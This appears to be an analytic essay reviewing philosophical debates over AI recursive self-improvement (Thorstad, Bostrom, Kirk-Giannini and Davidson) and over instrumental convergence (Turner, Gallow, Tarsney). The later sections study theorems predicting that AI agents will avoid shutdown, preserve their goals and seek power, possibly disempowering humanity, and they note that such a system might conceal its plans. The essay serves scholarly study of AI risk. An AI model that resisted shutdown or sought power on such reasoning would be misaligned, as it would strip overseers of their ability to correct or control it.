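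Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. The industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold over the period, and companies compensated with far more labour and money. An AI researcher could hold more knowledge in memory than a person can, which would remove one cause of the decline. But Thorstad thinks the underlying cause lies in the problems rather than the people working on them, so machines will run into it too.

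The third reason is bottlenecks. If an algorithm takes 100 seconds to run and engineers make nine-tenths of that work instantaneous, it still takes 10 seconds. That is ten times faster, but further work on those parts won't help. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and extends it to self-improvement as a whole. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

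Physical limits are related to bottlenecks, but some are permanent. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together produces heat, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. Engineers may get around some of them, but growth will slow while they look for solutions.

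Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes they were to explain what "intelligent" means here.

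This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure on which performance rises exponentially, and the odds of winning would be one. The odds would be weak evidence that intelligence grows exponentially, since few people would say that a program with a hundred times better odds is a hundred times more intelligent. But the same doubt applies to the rating, so we can't tell from either scale how fast intelligence has grown.

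### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's formula

Thorstad then asks whether the arguments for a singularity are strong enough to overcome these reasons. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is only one example. It may show that a small advantage once led to a large gain, but the thesis has to hold at every step of a long process. The example also comes from the earliest years of computing, when easy discoveries were still available and no bottleneck had appeared.

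He also accuses Chalmers of sliding between intelligence and the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers had said that his argument would work equally well for any other ability that can increase itself, so he could restate the example using only design ability. Thorstad answers that the example would then fail for two reasons. Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all. The example also needs Turing to be only slightly better at design than an average person, but his achievement is good evidence that he was much better. These objections defeat the example but leave open whether the thesis is true, and Thorstad claims only that Chalmers has not supported it.

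Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides the process into two quantities. *Optimization power* is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Then

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

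Suppose that the system does the design work itself, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. How I grows then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows at a rate proportional to I, which means it grows exponentially. A system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, but it must also gain twice as much to double again, so every doubling takes the same time.

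If recalcitrance is 1/I, the system becomes easier to improve as its intelligence, I, increases, and I grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to I². A system twice as intelligent improves four times as fast but must gain twice as much intelligence to double again, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 9 months, the next two take 4.5 and 2.25 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 18 months in total. If recalcitrance rises instead, for example as the square root of I, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

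By Thorstad's account, the first doubling in Bostrom's model takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and the curve heads for infinity at 18. The figure for the first doubling looks wrong, because a plain hyperbola that ends at 18 months doubles at 9. It is right if human engineers continue to help. Suppose that their work alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system begins by contributing as much as they do and contributes more as it improves. If x is its intelligence as a multiple of the starting level, and k is ln 2 divided by 18 months, then

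dx/dt = kx(1 + x), which gives x = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)).

On this curve, x reaches 2 after 7.5 months, 1,000 after just under 18 months, and infinity at 18 months. The first doubling is shorter because of the extra effort at the start.

Thorstad counts five suggestions in Bostrom's book for how recalcitrance might be kept low. Three could well happen: engineers might simplify the first emulation of a human brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that each would help, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence. The other two are that a single clever insight in software might be enough, or that a system with sufficiently general reasoning might apply that reasoning to itself. He considers these restatements of the singularity hypothesis, since Bostrom offers no evidence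 that either is likely.

Bostrom supports the specific assumption that recalcitrance equals 1/I by supposing that systems have historically doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that each unit of improvement has required less effort than the last. Thorstad's best criticism is that the effort was far from constant, since the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research by the end. Bostrom also treats capacity as intelligence, and Thorstad has already argued that intelligence grows more slowly. Once both problems are corrected, recalcitrance appears to have been rising, in which case growth would be slower than exponential on Bostrom's own formula.

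### "Rebooting the Singularity"

*Rebooting the Singularity* replies to several recent critics, including Thorstad. Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, wrote it with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. When Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the paper in July 2025, he said of the singularity that there are "more good arguments for it and fewer good arguments against it" than many philosophers assume.

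Kirk-Giannini and Davidson first separate a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Both predict rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, but only the strong version includes growth assumptions of the kind Thorstad attacks. They argue that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* contains a similar position: the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time.

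Thorstad's tenfold limit shows why the weak version matters. As he argues, the limit is a reason to doubt an explosion, because a process that can never run more than ten times faster cannot keep accelerating indefinitely. But if AI research ran ten times faster for two years, it would produce twenty years of progress at the old rate. A safety researcher who expects to need a decade to solve some problem would then have one year.

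Thorstad had partly anticipated this. He commends attempts to argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but says they face three extra difficulties. If powerful systems emerge slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system could dominate the world. Less powerful systems would also be less able to cause an existential catastrophe, which is far worse than a financial crash or even a misfired weapon. And if the danger is distant, safety work done now may be useless for the systems that eventually matter. The third difficulty mostly disappears if the weak hypothesis is true and the rapid period begins soon, but the other two remain. Someone who relies on the weak hypothesis still has to show that the systems at the end of the rapid period could overpower humanity, which fast progress alone does not establish.

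The second move is to defend the strong hypothesis with a mathematical model of growth. The main quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same performance needs half as much computing. Suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of hardware. When their software doubles, the hardware can run twice as many of them, so the research effort doubles too.

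After each doubling of software, the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because the easier ideas have already been found, but twice as much research is done each month. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last. The table gives three cases, and its last column assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
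|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 53 years |

With r at 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.5, then 7.6, and the infinite series adds up to less than five years, though something would stop the process before the series finished. With r at 0.7, the doublings take 12, 16 and 22 months, so progress slows even though AI systems do all the work. The strong hypothesis holds only if r is above 1.

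The weak hypothesis can hold even if progress slows throughout. If the first doubling took one month instead of a year, software could still improve 32-fold in ten months with r at 0.7. People living through those months might still find the pace worrying.

### Which of Thorstad's reasons survive

The model already includes diminishing returns, so it accounts for the argument that good ideas become harder to find. Even at r = 1.5, every doubling needs 59% more research than the last, but growth still accelerates because each doubling increases research effort by more than that. Thorstad notes that many defenders of the hypothesis, including Davidson in 2021, build diminishing returns into their own models. He presents this as a concession and does not discuss how those models can still produce explosive growth.

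In Thorstad's own example, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while yearly research rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings. If the total stock of research grew at about the same rate as yearly research, each doubling of the stock produced roughly five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. The semiconductor industry had very good returns by this measure. Its growth did not explode, because chips were not doing the research and doubling capacity therefore did not double the number of researchers. The 18-fold fall in research productivity is strong evidence against Bostrom's claim that effort was constant, but it does not show that a loop in which machines supply the effort would slow down.

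The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits still hold in part. A software explosion would not need new factories, mines or power stations at first. But AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on computers, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only so many. If experiments take up a tenth of the research process and cannot go faster, research as a whole still cannot speed up more than tenfold. Extra researchers could make up for scarce hardware if they were clever enough to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Otherwise, they would have to wait for computer time.

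The argument about intelligence also holds, though its consequences change. Software that needs half as much computing is not twice as intelligent, so a thousandfold gain in software efficiency might be a modest gain in intelligence. If each doubling adds one equal step of intelligence, then with r at 1.5 the steps would come faster and faster, but ten doublings would add only ten steps. Intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate but might stay far below the level Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind. Whether ten steps would be dangerous depends on how large each one is, which the model does not specify.

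Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to assess. An estimate of r is the kind of evidence he asked for, because it concerns actual growth in the quantity that matters. But one estimate that Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite, from a survey of research productivity by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024), has a 90% confidence interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The lower end implies slowing growth, and the upper end implies a rapid explosion. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies, because researchers measure r over a past period and it may fall below 1 as software approaches the best possible. An estimate above 1 is therefore better evidence for a period of acceleration than for sustained acceleration.

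A further assumption is that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. When Kirk-Giannini posted the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who work on existential risk, a commenter objected that a second copy of an AI system is not like a second human researcher, who brings different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. Her copies would start out alike, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. A company that hired more people instead would soon have to take less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would be worth about as much as she was, but thought that a company staffed entirely by copies would share all her blind spots.

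This objection could reverse the result. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers raises useful research by only 41%. At r = 1.5, the next doubling of software still needs 59% more research, so it takes about 1.12 times as long as the last, and growth slows even though r is well above 1. Kirk-Giannini said he was confident that the relationship is close to proportional, but admitted that this is not true by definition. Neither he nor the commenter had evidence from AI systems that could do a researcher's whole job, since none existed.

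### From working paper to forum

Thorstad circulated a first version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* in November 2022 as a working paper at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In its abstract, he called the growth assumptions "implausible". The institute's web page for the paper uses the stronger phrase "scientifically implausible". In the published abstract, he called them "undersupported". Elsewhere he changed "very low credence" to "low credence", and he added "though others may disagree" after saying that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

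These changes are real, and they match what his argument can show. Poor arguments from Chalmers and Bostrom are much better evidence for "undersupported" than for "implausible". But Thorstad does not say why he changed the wording, so the changes cannot count as "claim changed" on the uptake scale.

Thorstad credits one addition to a critic, an anonymous referee who pressed him to discuss scaling laws. These laws relate a neural network's error rate to its size, data and computing power. In a long footnote, Thorstad replies that the leading laws predict far less than hyperbolic growth and, on the usual figures, less than proportional growth. He adds that under these laws a shortage of one input can hold back the others, and that most researchers who study them doubt that current trends will continue. This exchange counts as "answered", and readers know about it only because Thorstad mentioned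 the referee.

Davidson is also in the acknowledgements because he commented on a draft, and he later criticised the argument in print. Thorstad sought comments from someone whose earlier work he was disputing, which is a good sign for the exchange.

Kirk-Giannini told forum readers that he hoped to place the reply in a journal, but no journal version has turned up. He was then editing a collection on AI safety for the journal that had published Thorstad, so a refusal by philosophy journals to cover the subject is unlikely to be the reason. In June 2025 he had also asked on social media for recent skeptical remarks to quote, adding, "The more well known the person, the better!" Quoting well-known people is a sensible way to show that a view is common, but under tempered equality he should look for the best skeptical arguments, whoever made them.

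Thorstad does not appear to have published an answer. He discussed his views with the podcaster Jacob Haimes in an interview recorded in October 2025, three months after the reply came out. In the show notes for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, the readings on the hypothesis include the survey by Erdil and colleagues and an article on whether the returns to software research point towards a singularity, but not *Rebooting the Singularity*. In published papers, then, the exchange has had two turns, like the exchanges over Chalmers and Walsh.

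The arguments went back and forth more often on the Effective Altruism Forum. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, condensed Thorstad's paper for the forum on 22 May 2024, and Thorstad answered comments himself. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, said he had read only the summary. He objected that Thorstad had conflated a fast takeoff with a slower one that is still hyperbolic, and that economic models can produce hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied within an hour and a half that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons and that he had never called them decisive.

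This was correct, but it did not address Sevilla's point. Two days later Sevilla spelled out the argument that if AI can replace most human work, and if economic output can pay for more AI workers, standard models of innovation predict hyperbolic growth. Thorstad answered that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that the economic version was a fringe view which professional economists could discuss by themselves. He told Sevilla's institute to "publish your work in a leading economics journal" if it wanted to contribute, probably by employing researchers with doctorates and posts in economics, and otherwise to defer to the literature.

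Matthew Barnett, another commenter, saw no such distinction, because economists generally regard technological innovation as the main cause of long-term growth. Barnett had the stronger argument. Thorstad's evidence about falling research productivity and his point about bottlenecks both come from economists who study growth. He can't use their findings against the singularity and then treat their models as a separate subject when someone uses them to argue for it.

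Thorstad correctly identified two confusions in Sevilla's comment. Growth that jumps to a higher rate and stays there is not accelerating, and neither is growth of 10% every year. But he called it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating economic growth had been the norm for most of history. He said that growth had moved from slower modes to faster ones, each of them steady. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought this sounded much like saying that growth had accelerated over time. Over a long enough period the two descriptions are equivalent, although a few separate jumps would be weaker evidence for a smooth hyperbolic curve.

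In response to the advice about economists, Greenblatt said he knew people who had considered arguing with economists about explosive growth, and that he had advised against it. He suspected that the economists' real position would be "this is crazy, so I reject the premise", and did not expect to learn much from them or to gain much by persuading them. He thought anyone who did want to try would do better to start with conversations than with a paper.

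Both attitudes make criticism less effective. Longino's norm allows for expertise, so Thorstad may ask that people who make economic claims know economics. But Sevilla had given him an argument to answer, and Thorstad responded by telling him what credentials to look for when hiring. Greenblatt dismissed in advance a group of critics who know a great deal about growth. He may be right about how they would react, but if a field avoids the experts most likely to object, the lack of objections from them is weak support for its claims.

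Other readers of Harris's summary responded to the argument itself. One, posting as RobertM, asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an intelligence explosion already under way. He also pointed out that bottlenecks had not prevented machines from becoming far better than people at chess and Go. Another, calebp, argued that shortages in AI research are not independent, since a company that runs out of data can use computing power to generate more or design algorithms that need less. Harris defended Thorstad against Sevilla, arguing that an economy growing ten times faster would not show that AI could overpower humanity.

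Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested an intermediate definition, in which the economy grows more than tenfold in a decade, or about 26% a year. This was useful because both sides could measure it. Even if Thorstad rejected a thousandfold rise in intelligence, he would still have to say whether he expected the economy to grow that fast.

The forum discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity* also produced a correction before any journal had published the paper. The commenter who objected to the copies of Ava had checked the draft against the survey by Erdil and colleagues, and found that the draft gave the lower end of the confidence interval as 0.082 instead of 0.82. The commenter also questioned one of the central estimates of r. Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct both, explaining that he had meant to use the survey's simpler estimate of 1.66 but had mistakenly taken a figure from a more complex model.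 The change is small and moves the numbers slightly in his favour.

### AI systems in AI research, 2026

When Thorstad published his paper, AI systems that contribute to AI research were mostly a prediction, but by 2026 companies were reporting on them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures come from the company that sells Claude, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

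Even if these figures are accurate, they measure how much of the work AI does, while the growth argument depends on how much faster the work goes. Thorstad's rule for bottlenecks gives a rough estimate of the speedup. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run at most 1.35 times faster. At 90%, the limit would be ten times. AI's share can therefore rise for a long time with little effect on speed, then have a large effect as it nears 100%. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, because writing code is only part of research.

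In an independent test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they fit the idea that judgement about what to try and what counts as a finding could be the part of research that is hard to automate, as one would expect from Thorstad's bottleneck argument.

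Many researchers nevertheless take the weak hypothesis seriously. Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they disagreed about when it would happen. Their worry does not require hyperbolic growth, so Thorstad's paper gives them little reason to stop worrying, even if everything in it is right.

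None of this gives a value for r or shows how much useful research a company gains by running twice as many copies of a system. Finding out would require recording how much software improves for each unit of research as AI takes over more of that research, and checking whether successive doublings take less time. AI companies hold most of the necessary data. Borgerson's disclosure rule would require them to publish it before asking anyone to accept their claims about self-improvement, and Thorstad and his critics could then argue from the same data.

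## The philosophers' dispute over whether AI agents will seek power

The usual reason for expecting very intelligent machines to do something dangerous is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and power. Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that survival, resources and the preservation of its present goals, among other things, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. For example, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal. Bostrom inferred that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

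Catastrophe requires several more steps. Joe Carlsmith set out six premises in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. He argued that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also argued that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents that have the wrong goals but still seem attractive to deploy. His remaining premises were that some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the premises about difficulty and power-seeking, because if power helps with nearly every goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives an agent no reason to seek it.

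### Turner's theorem

Critics suspected that people who expect machines to seek power are attributing human drives to them, and the two camps argued about this online in 2019. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a machine learning conference in 2021) cites Yann LeCun, Anthony Zador and Melanie Mitchell for this suspicion and responds with a proof that makes no assumption about human drives.

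Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent in an environment, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The paper represents highly intelligent agents with optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that maximize discounted reward.

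Power, in this paper, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, one draws reward functions at random, works out how much an optimal agent could collect from that state under each of them, and takes the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control where it already is. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

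Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first switches it off, leaving only outcome A. The second keeps it running, and it can then move to B, C or D and stay there. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average value of A, and the state with three options has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of B, C and D.

We can also count goals. Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and values the four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 24 possible orders. A comes top in 6 and B, C or D in the other 18, so staying on is better under three-quarters of these goals.

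The proof uses symmetry, so it doesn't depend on particular numbers. If a goal favours A, swapping the values of A and B produces a goal that favours staying on, and two different goals never produce the same one. So whatever values we start with, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, which the option with fewer possibilities can never win. The theorem applies when the smaller set of possibilities would fit inside the larger one if we relabelled the states.

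They conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, since an agent that has been shut down can reach no other state. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of lasting outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour going elsewhere, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, but the theorem does not establish the paper's further conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. The paper leaves open "if, when, or why" power-seeking policies disempower other agents. It also acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of random ones.

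Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adds another limit: an action that leads to a more powerful state can be optimal less often, because getting there can be a detour. In one small environment, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and its alternative to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Turner also softened an informal statement of his results on a safety forum after noticing that one link he had drawn between power and instrumental convergence was partly true by definition. He has since warned against using a theorem about optimal policies to predict what trained systems will do.

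### Gallow on random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), attacks Bostrom's inference from what would help an agent to what it will pursue. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what it would give up, what it would risk and what else it could do, as well as what it would gain.

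Gallow then grants Bostrom the generous assumption that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random. Her desires give each possible world a value. Every world has the same expected value, its actual value is as likely to be above that average as the same distance below it, and the value of one world is independent of the value of another. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one action to another as the reverse.

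This is consistent with the count of 18 to 6, which depends on the agent making a further choice after it stays on. Suppose the agent with two buttons has the same four outcomes, but if it stays on, a machine picks B, C or D at random. Staying on is then worth the average of the three. A beats that average if it is worth 4 or 3 and falls below it if it is worth 2 or 1, so each button is the better choice under 12 of the 24 goals.

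Gallow finds the same tendency as Turner when later choices are available. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With ten prizes, she takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, and the chance of that is one in ten. Random desires therefore create a bias towards keeping choices open.

Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. She also tends to preserve her desires, at least in many simple decisions. Suppose she can either keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. Keeping her desires gives her access to two of the three possible outcomes. If all three have the same distribution of values, she keeps her desires two times in three.

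He denies that any of this makes extinction likely. Eliminating humanity might reduce Sia's choices, because other people create decisions for her to make. A bias towards choices is also different from a bias towards staying alive. If Sia gets a further choice only by playing Russian roulette and surviving, random desires make her more likely to play than to take a safe option that leaves her no further choice. And an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

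Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis has "grains of truth" but is "mostly false". "Mostly false" goes further than his results. He shows that for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them. But Bostrom claimed only that convergence holds in a wide range of situations, and a few exceptions do not refute that. Gallow says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions such an agent might face, so he cannot say how common the exceptions are. He does show that Bostrom's conclusion about catastrophe does not follow from random desires and instrumental rationality alone.

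### Thorstad's missing step

David Thorstad divides the convergence thesis into three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, even though most want some money.

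*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five objections to the formal results. The theorems prove something other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. They assume agents wise enough to defeat humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning. They leave out the designers, some of the threats they identify have easy fixes, and they concern agents with little moral understanding or motivation. The June 2026 revision, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), keeps the objections about the wrong premise and the easy fix, and adds one about what can be inferred from rearranged goals. It also challenges the informal argument that training will produce badly misaligned agents. Parts of the other three objections appear elsewhere in the revision, but Thorstad does not explain the change.

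Thorstad is right that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. But he describes the theorem too narrowly when he suggests that its natural use is to show that agents already pursuing disempowering goals will resist shutdown. The theorem covers most reward functions, including those of agents with no interest in ruling anyone. Such an agent might still take power if it decided that this was the only way to avoid shutdown. Thorstad acknowledges this possibility and rightly asks for an argument that agents would act this way. He quotes Turner's conjecture about resources, but not the paper's caveat that the link to disempowerment is unproven.

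His objection about easy fixes uses an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown outcome with a large network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever. If ten of these states are possible final outcomes, there are thirteen outcomes, counting B, C and D. By the earlier method, ten in thirteen random goals would lead the machine to Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then developers have an easy way to make most agents harmless. Or the defender could say that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are nearly the same and value them alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too.

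This is Thorstad's best argument, because the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. The ratio of 18 to 6 came from treating shutdown as one outcome and life as three. Anyone who uses such a ratio as a prediction has to show that the outcomes in the model match distinctions that real agents care about.

The new objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual goals by rearranging them. An agent that values shutdown at 4 and the alternatives at 1, 2 and 3 will switch itself off. Most rearrangements of those values would make it stay on, but it acts on the values it has. The theorem matters for this agent only if it could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad compares himself to someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more likely to commit a crime, even though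 more rearrangements of his values would then lead to one. He thinks that even imperfect training and moral learning could make a superintelligence similarly reliable.

Thorstad is right that Turner's model contains no training. But two safety researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, extended the results to trained agents in 2023. They suppose that a system learns some goal consistent with its training rewards, and prove under simplifying assumptions that it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad cites their paper without examining it, although it is the one he most needs to answer. In a forum discussion, Elstner and another commenter agreed that Turner's theorems are about selecting from a collection of agents, and one of them pointed to Krakovna's work as more direct support for predictions about a single trained agent.

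Thorstad's case against the informal argument is weaker. He accepts that small systems learn wrong goals, such as one that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that broadly trained systems will make errors large enough to cause catastrophe. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is poor evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because, as Thorstad says in the same paper, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly tell us its plans.

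### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to both critics. He accurately says that they found a lack of support for the thesis but did not prove it false, and he agrees that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general proof. He then tries to give such a proof for a modest version of the thesis.

Tarsney models choices as a decision tree that ends in a finite set of outcomes. An agent's power consists of the lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. A utility function assigns each outcome a value. A random agent's utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of values, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney proves results for four senses in which one option gives more power than another.

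| How option X compares with option Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y does, and more | Is more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends the lotteries available under Y in every direction | Almost certainly chooses X |
| X would include everything Y allows if we relabelled the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose X |
| X would extend Y in every direction if we relabelled the outcomes | Is more likely to choose X than Y |

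In the two-button example, relabelling A as B makes shutdown part of what staying on allows, so Tarsney's result guarantees only that staying on is at least as likely as shutdown. If the agent could also switch itself off later, staying on would allow everything that shutdown allows. The agent would then prefer staying on under 18 of the 24 goals and be indifferent under the other six.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make the claim that power is valuable true but uninteresting. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent that stands to gain power in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. His results thus concern what random agents choose, so he doesn't need to infer their choices from what would help them.

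Gallow and Tarsney still disagree about outcomes. Gallow thinks that an agent in the real world may care about what it does as well as what happens afterwards. Sia might dislike interrupting her calculation of π to take over the world, even if she could finish the calculation later. If the description of an outcome includes the agent's choices, two options never lead to the same outcome, so neither can allow every outcome that the other allows. Tarsney's results about inclusion then don't apply, and only his results about relabelled outcomes could help him. Tarsney discusses a related possibility, that an agent might dislike seeking power, and suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power. Seeking power may then still be the more likely choice on balance, but we can't be nearly certain that any particular agent will do so.

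He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first option lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. To know which option most agents will choose, we need to know what kinds of goals they tend to have.

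Tarsney argues that convergence is more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Convergence may have little predictive value in a world with many strong rivals, where pursuing power is risky and may require an agent to give up other things it wants. The dispute over growth affects this one because a sudden leap in intelligence is one way for a single system to get a good chance of near-absolute power.

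Tarsney does not defend the rest of the argument for catastrophe. He does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. He also does not assume that one agent's gain in power is another's loss. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each accept anything the others suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. He suspects that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves the proof to others. He responds to Gallow's distinction between "more likely" and "likely" by arguing that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about.

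### Agreement within the model

Formal models made this dispute clearer than the debate over Chalmers, in which neither side examined the assumption he considered most important. Turner, Gallow and Tarsney make different assumptions, but each starts by treating possible outcomes impartially, and each finds that random goals favour keeping options open in at least some decisions. They disagree about which outcomes to distinguish, how closely real goals resemble random ones, and how much an agent would sacrifice for power. Mathematics alone cannot settle these questions, and readers can easily overlook them when a theorem has a memorable title.

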